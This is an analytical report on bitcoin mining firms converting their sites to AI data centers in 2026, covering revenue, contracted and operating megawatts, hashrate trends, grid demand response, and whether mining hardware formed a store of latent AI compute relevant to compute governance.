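*Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (NewsBTC, 2026) is the source for Core Scientific's figures, and the company's mining revenue is its total revenue minus AI rent. *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 102 megawatts operating at Lake Mariner, 336 under construction there and 401 leased in Kentucky. *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives IREN's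 split between AI and mining.

The figure for HIVE's mining revenue comes from Basis Desk's *HIVE Q3 Bitcoin Revenue Drops to $76M Despite 49% Output Rise* (2026), which also reports that computing revenue rose 71%. HIVE earned $19.5 million from computing in the year to March 2026, an average of $4.9 million a quarter. A 71% rise would bring that average to about $8 million.

Of the roughly 4,530 megawatts contracted in the table, 680 are running, or 15%. The share is 22% if all 300 of Cipher's megawatts for Amazon were running, and 13% if IREN's contracts cover everything it has in operation or under construction. All three shares are below a quarter, as VanEck had expected.

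Core Scientific accounts for 71% of the 680 megawatts and rents all of its share to CoreWeave. Its Denton site makes up 39% of the total. Most of the evidence that mining firms can deliver AI capacity therefore comes from one supplier and one customer, under contracts from 2024 and early 2025.

The total should rise quickly over the winter. TeraWulf expects to add 168 megawatts by the end of December and another 168 by the end of March 2027. Core Scientific has about 105 megawatts left to hand over to CoreWeave, and IREN has about 300 in the last stage of construction. If all three deliver this capacity by spring, they will have about 1.4 gigawatts running. But IREN has already moved its target date for reaching $4 billion in annualized revenue from the end of 2026 to January 2027, and warned that it could slip to the end of February.

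The newer leases will take longer to deliver. Core Scientific's first capacity for AMD is due in the first half of 2027. CleanSpark's site in Georgia and TeraWulf's in Kentucky are due to start late that year. Bizouati-Kennedy says that none of the four big leases from summer 2026 will bring in revenue before 2027, but reports in the same article that Bitdeer's first phase is due by the end of 2026.

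### Does AI bring in 70% of miners' revenue?

Early in 2026, CoinShares forecast that listed miners could get up to 70% of their revenue from AI by the end of the year. The three firms with the most running capacity have passed that mark, with AI bringing in $478 million of their combined $537 million in third-quarter revenue, or 89%. A smaller company, Ionic Digital, got nearly 90% of its revenue from leasing.

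The sector as a whole is much further behind. Daodu (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI*, gives the lower share in the title. The company reports are consistent with it:

1. Adding HIVE to the three firms gives AI revenue of $487 million out of $621 million, or 78%.
2. Bitdeer had revenue of $320.7 million, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). Counting all of it as non-AI revenue lowers the share to 52%.
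3. Another $520 million or so of mining revenue would lower it to a third. That is a plausible quarter for MARA, Riot, CleanSpark and the other listed miners combined.

AI's share of revenue can also rise without any new AI capacity. If the estimate of a third is right, the sector earned about $973 million from everything except AI. Hashprice fell by 42.5% between 2 November and 6 December. If non-AI revenue fell by the same percentage, to about $560 million, and AI revenue stayed the same, AI's share would rise from 33% to 47%.

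Even then, AI revenue would have to grow 2.7 times to reach 70%, which is very unlikely by the end of December but could happen in spring 2027. IREN's target is worth $1 billion a quarter, and TeraWulf expects an annual rate of about $700 million, or $175 million a quarter, by the end of March. Adding Core Scientific's current rent and an average quarter of Cipher's rent from Amazon brings the total to about $1.48 billion. AI's share would then be 73% if mining income is at the December level, or 60% if it returns to its third-quarter level.

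IREN would supply two-thirds of that AI revenue, and it has to spend much of its income on chips. The share of a firm's revenue that comes from AI is therefore a poor measure of how much of its power has moved to AI.

Some mining revenue will also disappear because firms such as Core Scientific are giving up mining. PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) names American Bitcoin and BitFuFu among the few listed companies that still focus on mining.

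### How large a share of AI's power?

Comparing mining firms with the whole AI industry requires converting their IT load into grid power. Core Scientific needs 1.55 megawatts of grid power for each megawatt it leases. At that ratio, the 680 megawatts of IT load correspond to about 1.1 gigawatts of grid power. Counting all of Cipher's capacity for Amazon as IT load raises the total to 1.5 gigawatts.

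Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Capacity has grown since then, so the table also includes results for double that amount. The figures for the United States are based on the assumption that it has half to three-quarters of the world's AI capacity.

For a broader comparison, the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* estimated that data centers worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 45% of it in the United States, and projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate between those figures would put 2026 use at about 546 terawatt-hours, an average draw of 62 gigawatts.

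| Compared with | Power | Mining firms' running AI sites (1.1–1.5 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers worldwide, end of 2025 | 30 GW | 4–5% |
| The same, if capacity has doubled | 60 GW | 2–3% |
| AI data centers in the United States | 15–45 GW | 2–10% |
| All data centers worldwide, 2026 | 62 GW | About 2% |
| All data centers in the United States, 2026 | 28 GW | 4–5% |

The last two rows somewhat overstate the share because they compare the maximum power that mining firms' sites can draw with the average power that other data centers use. Mining firms probably supply 2% to 5% of the world's AI data center power.

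Mining firms would become much more important suppliers of AI computing if they fulfilled their contracts. These cover 4.5 to 5.2 gigawatts of IT load, which corresponds to 7 to 8 gigawatts of grid power, or about a quarter of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. But most of the sites are due in 2027 and 2028, when world capacity will be larger. If it reaches 100 gigawatts by then, the contracts would amount to 7% or 8% of it.

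The share also depends on which companies count as miners. These figures leave out Crusoe. Including its Abilene data center would raise the share considerably, but that site was not converted from one of Crusoe's mines.

### Which AI developers use the sites?

Microsoft is the clearest case of a large AI company already using a miner's site. Its first data hall at IREN's Childress campus has been operating since the third quarter of 2026. Amazon started paying rent to Cipher at about the same time.

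OpenAI and Meta rent computing from CoreWeave, so some of their work probably runs in Core Scientific's buildings. But CoreWeave can move customers between data centers, and its contracts don't show which building a customer uses.

Anthropic has made the largest commitment of any publicly named customer, but its direct lease with TeraWulf won't provide any computing until late 2027. Hut 8's River Bend site will also serve Anthropic. Riot's and Hut 8's newest tenants remain unnamed. IREN has $7.2 billion of contracts with customers including AI developers, frontier labs and sales partners, but gives no breakdown of that total.

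Companies seldom say whether they will use a site to train models or to run them. Knowing which chips a site has isn't enough to tell, because a GB300 cluster can do both, and a tenant can switch between the two as its needs change.

Some of these tenants are also building their own data centers. Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* cites Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein argue that miners are really selling earlier access to power. If so, AI developers will have less reason to sign new leases once their own sites are connected to the grid, though existing leases would still bind them.

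## What is given up when a mine becomes an AI data center?

When a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data center, Bitcoin loses some of its hashrate and the grid loses a customer that can switch off within minutes. So far Bitcoin has lost little this way, and low prices have shut down far more machines than conversions to AI have. The loss to the grid could be larger, since AI data centers have only begun to show that they can cut their power use on request.

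### How the difficulty adjusts

Bitcoin's software adjusts mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks. It multiplies the difficulty by two weeks divided by the time the blocks actually took. In November 2026, BTC Mining Markets recorded a 15.4-day period, after which difficulty fell by 9.13%, and a 13.0-day period, after which it rose by 7.61%.

If half the world's mining machines stopped just after an adjustment, blocks would arrive every 20 minutes until the next adjustment four weeks later, then every ten minutes again. A loss of hashrate therefore slows payments only temporarily.

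Analysts estimate the hashrate by multiplying the difficulty by 2³² and dividing by the average number of seconds between blocks (TheEnergyMag, 2025). Blocks arrive at random, so an estimate from one day's 144 blocks is typically off by about 8%, and one from 2,016 blocks by about 2%. On 26 November 2026 the network went 98 minutes without a block, according to 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). When blocks average ten minutes apart, a gap that long occurs by chance about every 130 days, so it isn't evidence of a mass shutdown.

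### Hashrate in 2026

The table converts difficulty into the hashrate that would produce a block every ten minutes, in exahashes (quintillion guesses) per second. The first three difficulty figures come from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) and the last two from BTC Mining Markets.

| Date | Difficulty | Implied hashrate | Compared with the peak |
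|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 155.97 trillion | 1,116 EH/s | Peak |
| Mid-June 2026 | 124.93 trillion | 894 EH/s | −20% |
| October 2026 | 148.36 trillion | 1,062 EH/s | −5% |
| 14 November 2026 | 134.82 trillion | 965 EH/s | −14% |
| 27 November 2026 | 145.09 trillion | 1,039 EH/s | −7% |

Bitcoin's hashrate fell about 4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin hashrate posts first-quarter drop for first time in 6 years*. The 30-day averages in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) fell 5.8%, from 1,066 EH/s in the first-quarter edition to 1,004 in the second, and then to 940 in the third.

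### How much of the fall came from AI?

The figures in VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) don't support its claim that the move to AI is the proximate cause of the decline in Bitcoin's hashrate. The hashrate had fallen by 146 EH/s from its November 2025 peak, but the 11 large listed miners in VanEck's table lost only 7 EH/s combined in the first quarter.

That small total combines larger cuts and additions. Core Scientific, TeraWulf, Cipher, IREN and Keel, which are all leaving mining for AI, cut 23 EH/s, while Riot, Bitdeer and MARA added 19 EH/s. TheEnergyMag found a similar pattern. The 23 EH/s cut equals 37% of the network's decline in Philpot's figures, but AI probably caused a smaller share than that. For example, Keel sold its Latin American mines, and the new owner may have kept the machines running.

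Other causes had effects at least as large:

- **Low prices:** In the second-quarter edition, Philpot estimated that 252 EH/s of less profitable machines were switched off, most of them already retired.
- **Weather:** A storm in late January took about 200 EH/s offline, according to Harper, Dorey and colleagues (2026), in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*. Difficulty fell by 11.16% on 7 February.
- **Inspections in China:** Philpot links a loss of about 13% of China's capacity to enforcement in Xinjiang in December 2025.
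- **War in Iran:** Strikes and damage to the grid removed about 7 EH/s.

These figures overlap, because a machine shut down by the storm may also have been unprofitable. They also cover different periods, so they don't add up to the total decline.

Moving machines abroad lowers the world's hashrate only while they are in transit. Between March and June 2026, the United States lost 30 EH/s. The three countries where Philpot found gains, Venezuela, Paraguay and Bolivia, added only 2.5 EH/s, so most of the lost American hashrate had not visibly reappeared elsewhere by June.

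The autumn recovery is further evidence that bitcoin's price mattered more than AI. Bitcoin rose from the low $60,000s in mid-2026 to about $81,000 in late October, and the implied hashrate rose by 19% from its June low, even though mining firms were still converting sites. Cooler weather probably helped too.

AI may have had a larger effect on the growth of mining. Harper and Farahani (2026) argue in *Bitcoin Difficulty Is Down Year Over Year for the Second Time* that money and power that would once have gone into new mines now go into AI. This effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how many mines the firms would have built at 2026 prices without AI.

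### Is Bitcoin less secure?

Computers on the Bitcoin network accept the valid chain of blocks that took the most work to produce. An attacker with more hashrate than all other miners combined can therefore secretly build a longer chain, publish it and replace recent blocks. This lets the attacker take back a payment after receiving the goods or keep other people's transactions out of the ledger, but not spend other people's coins.

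The hashrate an attacker needs is proportional to the honest miners' hashrate. Matching 1,039 EH/s takes about 3.8 million Antminer S21 XPs, which draw 14 gigawatts. At the June low, an attack would have needed about 14% less hashrate, or 3.3 million machines drawing 12 gigawatts. That is still more machines than anyone could easily buy and more power than almost anyone could find.

Idle machines are a cheaper source, but an attacker who bought all 252 EH/s that Philpot estimated were switched off would have held only about 20% of the total hashrate. Growing demand for AI also makes it harder for an attacker to find gigawatts of electricity.

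Some analysts think a move to AI could even help Bitcoin by spreading mining among more owners. CoinDesk (2026) reports that listed US miners have accounted for over 40% of the world's hashrate. VanEck's 11 firms had 287 EH/s, or about 29% of Philpot's total, so the share depends on which firms and dates are included. Philpot's figures don't yet show mining spreading across countries, as the United States, Russia and China together still had about 66% in the third quarter. Many miners also let a few large pools choose transactions, so more owners wouldn't necessarily mean more independent decisions.

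Bitcoin's price is a bigger concern for its security than the loss of mining sites to AI. At $43,230 a coin, the 450 new coins miners receive each day are worth about $19 million, compared with $56 million at the record price of around $125,000. Over time, that income limits how much hashrate miners can afford to run.

### What a mine does for the grid

A miner that switches off gives up only its current income. At the hashprice of early December 2026, an S21 XP earns about $59 per megawatt-hour, so the miner is better off stopping when electricity costs more than that.

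Miners in Texas can earn money from this in several ways. Suppose a 100-megawatt mine has a contract to buy electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour and the market price rises to $2,000 for four hours:

1. The mine would have used 400 megawatt-hours, which would have earned about $24,000 from mining.
2. It switches off and sells the electricity back at the market price for $800,000.
3. It still pays $12,000 for the electricity under its contract, which leaves $788,000.

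The grid operator ERCOT also pays some customers to be ready to cut their power use. Large customers can save on transmission charges, which depend on how much power they draw during the 15 minutes of highest demand on the grid in each month from June to September.

Riot's mine in Rockdale shows how large these payments can be. During a heat wave in August 2023, Riot earned $31.7 million in credits, of which about $24.2 million came from power it didn't use and $7.4 million from grid programs. The 333 bitcoins it mined that month were worth roughly $9 million. VanEck's *Mid-January 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) cites $6.2 million in power credits for Riot in a cooler season. The company has since leased part of Rockdale to an AI lab.

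Critics object that a mine adds to electricity demand all year and is then paid to cut that demand when the grid is most strained, and that other customers may have to cover those payments. *Can Bitcoin Stop Climate Change?* (Ibañez and Freier, 2023) concludes that mining could plausibly help a grid use more renewable power, but describes the evidence as insufficient and contested.

The 200 EH/s of mining that went offline during the January storm would have used about 4 gigawatts at the network's average efficiency in late 2025, about 20 joules per trillion guesses. The machines were on several grids, and some may have lost power rather than been switched off by choice, but few other industries could cut so much demand so quickly.

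### Can AI data centers do the same?

Luxor's Ethan Vera told Philpot that miners can shut down instantly, "something the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do". Luxor sells services to miners, so it has an interest in this view. Trials suggest that AI data centers can do part of the job.

In May 2025, the company Emerald AI tested its software on a cluster of 256 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The software sorted jobs by how much each could be delayed, then slowed or paused the flexible ones while the urgent ones continued. The cluster used 25% less power for three hours while still meeting the performance limits set for each type of job.

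Emerald AI ran a second trial in London in December 2025 with the utility National Grid and the cloud company Nebius, and published the results in 2026. A cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips followed more than 200 requested power levels and cut its power use by up to 40%.

Both clusters were tiny. Even at a kilowatt per chip, the Phoenix cluster would have drawn only about a quarter of a megawatt, so it reduced its demand by no more than 64 kilowatts. Operators of large sites may also find it harder to slow a training run that needs all its chips to work in step. Google has gone beyond trials. In 2025 it agreed with two US utilities to reduce AI work when electricity demand is high.

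If a 100-megawatt AI site can cut a quarter of its load, it frees 25 megawatts for the grid, while a mine of the same size can free nearly all 100. The AI site could free the rest by running on backup generators, but air-quality permits usually limit how long they can run.

AI operators also need a much higher price to stop. Microsoft's contract with IREN is worth about $1,100 per megawatt-hour, or 19 times what an S21 XP earns. The operator loses less if the work can wait until the evening, but a chatbot user can't wait three hours for an answer.

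Texas no longer leaves the decision to cut power use entirely to the operator. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, sets rules for customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. If a shortage forces a utility to disconnect customers, it must be able to cut power to most of these large customers that connect after 31 December 2025. The grid operator, ERCOT, can also tell sites with backup generators to use them in an emergency. A separate voluntary program pays large customers to reduce demand.

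These rules protect the grid in rare emergencies, but they don't make an AI site cut its power use during ordinary price rises, as a mine does. A mine that connected before 2026 may also be exempt from the disconnection rule, although the rule could apply if its conversion needs a larger connection.

### Where the mining machines go

Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026) reports that American Bitcoin has 45 days to remove the machines from the 200 megawatts of capacity that Hut 8 wants back. These machines run at 14.9 EH/s, or 1.4% of the network's total, and are about as efficient as an S21 XP, which makes them worth moving.

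American Bitcoin expects about $243 million for clearing this space, or $1.2 million per megawatt. That is more than CoinShares' estimate of the cost of a new mine, so the payments could cover a replacement. But American Bitcoin receives most of the money over three years and needs a new site much sooner.

Owners of older machines have fewer options. At the December hashprice, an S19K Pro covers its electricity only below about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Belov. VanEck expects state-backed miners with surplus hydropower or gas to buy such machines. Those purchases make sense where power is nearly free, but VanEck also reports prices above 6 cents in many parts of Russia, too high even for an S21 XP. Ibañez and Freier note that supposedly obsolete machines still have resale value, and that owners can keep them to run when a grid has surplus power.

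### Could a site return to mining?

An AI data center still has the substation that a mine needs, so its owner could install mining machines again. The owner would probably have to adapt the cooling or put the machines in containers outside. The main obstacles are the lease and the cost of the building.

Core Scientific's AI rent is about $930,000 a year per megawatt of grid power. Mining with S21 XP machines would leave $77,000 after electricity at the December hashprice, so AI rent would have to fall by 92% to match it. At the early November hashprice, rent would have to fall by only about half. In both cases, the owner would also have to buy the mining machines.

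Debt makes a voluntary return to mining less likely. Riot's estimate of $6 million per megawatt of IT load equals about $3.9 million per megawatt of grid power at Core Scientific's ratio. Interest on that amount at 7.75% would cost $300,000 a year, four times what mining would leave in December. But if the owner went bankrupt and no AI company wanted the site, a buyer might get it cheaply enough to mine there.

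Most of the firms leaving mining have no plan to return. VanEck's May report gives these plans, except for Core Scientific's later date:

| Firm | Plan for its mining business |
|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Stop by the end of 2026 |
| Cipher | Leave by the end of July 2027 |
| TeraWulf | Leave by the next halving, around April 2028 |
| IREN and Keel | Leave over several years, with no fixed date |
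| Riot, MARA, CleanSpark and Bitdeer | Partial move to AI |

Cipher's last mine, in Odessa, Texas, has stayed open because it has a favorable fixed-price power contract. HIVE also keeps both its mining and AI computing businesses, and still earns most of its revenue from mining. Hut 8 has moved its mining into American Bitcoin, which it controls, so it would still benefit if bitcoin recovered.

A firm that owns both mines and AI data centers can't always move power freely between them. In December 2026, the miner Soluna agreed to give the investment firm Spring Lane Capital $10 million and stakes in three planned AI projects. In return, Soluna would get the right to redirect power from two of its Texas mines without Spring Lane's consent.

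## Was cryptocurrency mining a store of latent compute?

Cryptocurrency mining was a store of latent compute, but mostly in the form of power connections rather than chips. Latent compute here means chips, sites or power already in place for another purpose that someone could turn to AI within a stated time and at a stated cost. By the estimates in this section, Ethereum's miners could have supplied the equivalent of 4,000 to 210,000 A100s within a year of the Merge, but only for small jobs. Bitcoin's mines had room for more than ten times as much, but using it required spending tens of billions of dollars on buildings and new chips.

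### Latent compute and hardware overhang

Writers on AI risk call a related idea hardware overhang, or computing overhang. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time someone finds them, "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power" are already available. Copies of the new AI could spread across that hardware and soon outnumber people.

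AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* has a similar definition, in which people divert existing hardware to AI as soon as the software is ready. Neither text discusses how hard it would be to divert the hardware. Latent compute is about that step: who owns the hardware, what has to change before it can run AI, and how long the change takes. Latent compute can also have a different trigger. An overhang begins with a software breakthrough, whereas Ethereum's GPUs became available because of a change in Ethereum's rules.

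According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also warns that more hardware in the world makes it harder to limit how much an AI can reach. It also gives small projects, which may be less careful, a better chance of success.

Some readers doubted that there would be unused hardware. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one commenter argued that if hardware is cheap and makes an AI better, its developers will have bought plenty long before the AI reaches human level. Another said that any overhang had probably been used up already.

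The events of 2022 tested this idea by accident and on a small scale. The Merge freed millions of GPUs in September, and ChatGPT set off the AI boom eleven weeks later. AI companies could have bought used mining cards at falling prices, but they waited for H100s instead. This shows that a large amount of idle hardware may be of little use to the software that arrives. It doesn't refute Muehlhauser and Bostrom, because ChatGPT was not the human-level AI they had in mind.

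Better software can make old hardware more useful. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by hippke, reports that the modern chess program Stockfish, running on a PC from 1994, plays at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. Chess programs built on neural networks did not adapt as well to slow machines. Language models are also neural networks, but compressing their weights has made them much easier to run on old hardware. An 8 GB card can now run models that would not have fitted in 2022, so any estimate of latent compute should state the date it applies to.

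More recent writers often use "overhang" in a different sense. *Taboo "compute overhang"* says the term has no agreed definition and suggests measuring how quickly the largest training runs could grow. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how fast leading labs could improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. This sense comes from debates about pausing AI, where the concern is that if chips keep improving during a pause, labs might leap ahead when it ends. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people who make this argument often don't say whether they think a pause would do harm or just less good than its supporters hope.

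AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause followed by a rapid catch-up, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Jet engines improved during those years, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose quickly for two years. The engine came from aircraft, so this is also a case of latent capacity, which car builders took about five years to use.

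### How much AI computing did Ethereum's GPUs hold?

An upper limit is easy to calculate and can be compared with a large training run from the same year. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, was trained on 780 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training it took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

1. About 20 million GPUs were mining Ethereum, by the estimate from Tom's Hardware.
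2. Suppose each multiplied matrices as fast as an RTX 3080, at 59.5 TFLOPS. Together they would reach 1.19 billion TFLOPS.
3. An A100 is rated at 312 TFLOPS, so the fleet equals 3.8 million A100s.
4. If each A100 manages 117 TFLOPS in practice, as in the GPT-NeoX-20B run, they could do PaLM's arithmetic in 94 minutes.

Bitcoin's ASICs add nothing to the compute usable for AI training, and the estimate for GPUs has to be lowered for several reasons, so mining rigs could not have trained PaLM in 94 minutes.

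**Older cards.** The 20 million cards had the hashrate of only 9.5 million RTX 3080s, which cuts the total to 1.8 million A100s. Some of that hashrate, though it is hard to say how much, came from ASICs, AMD cards and old Nvidia cards, none of which have tensor cores. *Green NFTs* (2022) uses the AMD RX 590, from 2018, as its typical mining card. That card makes 27.31 million guesses a second, so matching the network would have taken 33 million of them. At 163 watts each, they would have drawn 5.4 gigawatts, more than twice the 2.4 gigawatts that McDonald's method gives for the last days of mining.

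The fleet must therefore have been newer than that. McDonald found that typical mining hardware improved from 0.17 million guesses a second per watt in 2015 to 0.48 million in 2022, and the RX 590 is at the 2015 level. Kiffer and colleagues cite a source estimating that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022. But AMD's newer cards also mined efficiently and had no tensor cores, so efficiency doesn't show how many cards had them. The compute estimate assumes that cards with tensor cores produced 30% to 70% of the hashrate.

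Many mining cards had only 6 or 8 GB of memory, and compressing language models to four bits per weight was still new in 2022, so the estimate includes only 50% to 80% of the remaining capacity.

This estimate includes no deduction for slow links because it covers only jobs that fit on one card. Training a large model needs a separate estimate.

The cards were scattered among many owners, and the estimate assumes that these owners would have offered 5% to 30% of the suitable capacity for AI within a year. Even HIVE had moved only about 15% of its cards to AI or other computing after 15 months. Some of the rest were too old, but the estimate already includes a separate discount for older cards.

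Cards rented by the hour are often idle. Data center chips have idle time too. According to a footnote in Pilz and Heim, few of the AI workloads in one summary used more than 60% of the hardware. The estimate assumes that mining cards would have done 30% to 70% as much work as their speed suggests, relative to an A100 in a data center.

| Capacity left, in A100s | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
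| Upper limit | 3,800,000 | 3,800,000 |
| Adjusted to the real hashrate | 1,800,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Only cards with tensor cores | 540,000 | 1,270,000 |
| Enough memory | 270,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Slow links (small jobs only) | 270,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Offered by owners within a year | 14,000 | 300,000 |
| After extra idle time | 4,000 | 210,000 |

The high case is about 6% of the upper limit, and the low case is 0.1%. A group of 210,000 A100s would need a little over a day to do as much arithmetic as PaLM's training required, and 4,000 would need about two months.

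The estimate depends most on the assumption about what owners would have done, which differs by a factor of six between the two cases. No other assumption differs by more than a factor of 2.3. If HIVE's 15% held for all owners, the range would narrow to between 12,000 and 107,000 A100s. The uncertainty is therefore mainly commercial, and better data on the chips would not remove it. Owners had little reason to take on AI work in 2022, when there were few customers for small AI jobs.

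Bitpro's estimate, which implies 1 to 3 million usable cards, leads to a range close to the one in the table. If the cards were as fast as an RTX 3080, they would equal 190,000 to 570,000 A100s. The same discounts for owners and idle time reduce that to between 3,000 and 120,000.

Training a single large model requires the cards to be together, so the size of the whole fleet is a poor guide to whether miners could have done it. HIVE's 38,000 GPUs, one of the largest documented fleets, would equal at most 7,200 A100s. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own chips, which together are about as fast as 5,400 A100s. If gigabit connections between rigs slowed HIVE's cards as much as in the earlier example of a 20-billion-weight model, they would have done the work of about 900 A100s and taken nine months to train PaLM. This estimate is generous because a bigger cluster loses more time to its network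 and HIVE's cards were not all at one site.

Ethereum mining created no overhang in the sense that *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends, because no lab could have used the mining hardware to make the largest training runs larger.

### How much room was there at bitcoin mines?

Pilz and Heim estimate that mining used about 15 of the 45 gigawatts drawn by the world's data centers in 2021, with Bitcoin using roughly two-thirds of the 15. June 2024 is a reasonable starting point for miners' move into AI. CoreWeave signed its first big lease with Core Scientific that month, when Bitcoin was drawing about 16 gigawatts.

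1. Converting a mine takes a lot of capital, so take only the listed companies, with 30% to 40% of the hashrate. Their share of the power is 4.8 to 6.4 gigawatts.
2. Assume that a third to two-thirds of this is at sites that are large enough and in suitable places. That leaves 1.6 to 4.3 gigawatts.
3. At Core Scientific's ratio of 65%, this supports 1.0 to 2.8 gigawatts of critical IT load.
4. Pilz and Heim calculate that a megawatt of computers holds about 800 H100s. The sites therefore have room for 0.8 to 2.2 million H100s, which multiply matrices as fast as 2.6 to 6.9 million A100s.

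Step 2 is the guess that matters most. A careful survey of sites could replace it, but a survey couldn't replace the guess about GPU owners because most of those cards were sold or scrapped long ago.

Even the low case is 12 times the most that Ethereum's GPUs could have supplied. But the sites supply no computing until someone fills them with servers. Pilz and Heim's price for H100 servers in 2023 comes to $32 million per megawatt, so filling the sites would have cost $33 billion to $88 billion. Buildings at Riot's $6 million per megawatt would have added $6 billion to $17 billion.

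The store also took years to release. At the end of September 2026, more than two years after that first big lease, 680 megawatts were running, between a quarter and two-thirds of the estimated store. Yet mining firms have signed contracts for at least 4,500 megawatts, well above the high case. Some of the gap may come from errors in the estimate, and some mines have grown since 2024. But much of the contracted capacity is on land where nobody was mining, such as Core Scientific's site in Hunt County. Those sites had no latent supply, so the leases depend on the mining firm's skill at getting power.

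### Did mining speed up AI?

The argument that mining stored latent compute rests on timing. Bitcoin mining had paid for substations like the one at Denton before any AI company wanted them, which spared later tenants a long wait. CoreWeave, which had started as a miner, could also supply large companies at short notice. Microsoft reportedly arranged to get GPUs for OpenAI from CoreWeave in 2023. Daniel Newman, an analyst quoted in *An AI company you never heard of just raised $1 billion* (Goldman, 2024), said this was only to cover a short-term shortage.

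How much the mining sites helped depends on what AI developers were short of. Pilz and Heim thought that data center capacity could hardly grow by more than 40% a year, even if demand surged, because power and equipment would run out, but they expected chips to run out sooner. When chips are the main shortage, as was roughly the case in 2023, an empty building with power doesn't help developers expand faster. By 2025, CoreWeave was complaining about a lack of finished buildings with power, and the mining sites had become useful.

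The miners' GPUs became available just before AI companies ran short of chips, but they were the wrong kind. CoreWeave alone had more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. If those were all H100s, they were as fast as 790,000 A100s, nearly four times the high estimate for everything Ethereum's miners could have offered. Before the Merge, miners had also competed for gaming cards with AI researchers who used them, which pushed up the price.

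The time saved by using mining firms' sites can be roughly estimated. Their operating AI sites can draw 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts from the grid. The world's AI data centers stood at 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and if they are growing by 15 to 30 gigawatts a year, it takes them about two to five weeks to add 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts. If all the mining firms' sites had stayed mines and nobody had built replacements, the AI industry would therefore be a few weeks behind where it is. But developers would have built some of that capacity elsewhere, as Crusoe did in Abilene.

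This calculation treats every megawatt as equal, but a megawatt that is ready in 2025, when a lab is about to start a training run, is worth more to that lab than one ready in 2027. Mining sites probably saved CoreWeave and its customers much more than a few weeks. For AI as a whole, the sites were a minor source of capacity, and the mining chips were close to irrelevant. If the contracts for 2027 and 2028 go ahead, the effect will be larger, but more of it will come from new construction.

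### What would a count of AI chips miss?

Some researchers want governments to oversee AI through the computing power it uses. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this could work because large amounts of compute are easy to detect, governments can restrict access to chips and measure how many people have, and very few companies make them. Pilz and Heim add that data centers can be used to estimate each developer's capabilities. This oversight works best if the relevant hardware is known to be AI hardware.

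A government that counted only data center chips in 2022 would have left out up to 20 million mining GPUs. If it wanted to know who could train the next very large model, it would have missed almost nothing, because 38,000 poorly networked mining cards couldn't compete with a few thousand proper AI chips. The gap was much bigger if it wanted to limit how many copies of a finished model people could run. A small model runs well on one gaming card, and a government can't easily recall cards that shops have already sold. Bostrom worried about this situation, although the models that fit on such cards have so far been much weaker than the best ones.

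Nvidia's CMP 170HX is a more awkward case because its original specifications made it look unsuitable for AI, yet it had an A100's chip inside and owners later unlocked it. Xing estimates that Nvidia sold 12,000 to 37,000 of these cards in one year. Once unlocked, they would equal 6,000 to 19,000 A100s, which is a small number for the world but a large one for a single buyer. Regulators should therefore ask which chip is inside a product, which Nvidia could have told them in 2021, as well as how fast the product runs when it leaves the factory.

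The amount of warning also varies a great deal:

| What someone converts | What an outsider could notice | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A gaming card, for small AI jobs | An offer on a rental marketplace, or nothing | Hours or days |
| A locked mining card | Online guides and a jump in resale prices | Nearly four years to find a method, then hours for each card |
| A bitcoin mine | A lease, permits, building work on satellite images | At Denton, 7 months to the first 8 MW and 16 months to 131 MW |
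| A miner's request for future power | A place in the utility's queue | Often years |

Denton's first 8 megawatts could power about 6,000 H100s, and 131 megawatts could power about 100,000. Anyone watching the site would have had more than a year's warning before it could support the larger cluster. Chip orders are another early sign. Conversions that need neither construction nor new chips are the most dangerous to overlook, but they are small.

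Governments could also track power and sites. Pilz and Heim call megawatts one of the most useful proxies for a data center's computing capacity, because owners rarely publish how fast their hardware is. But they note that the measure is imprecise, since each generation of chips does more with the same power and hardware efficiency varies between data centers. Bitcoin mines are the extreme example. A 100-megawatt mine has no AI capacity today, but with new buildings and chips, its grid connection could support about 51,000 H100s.

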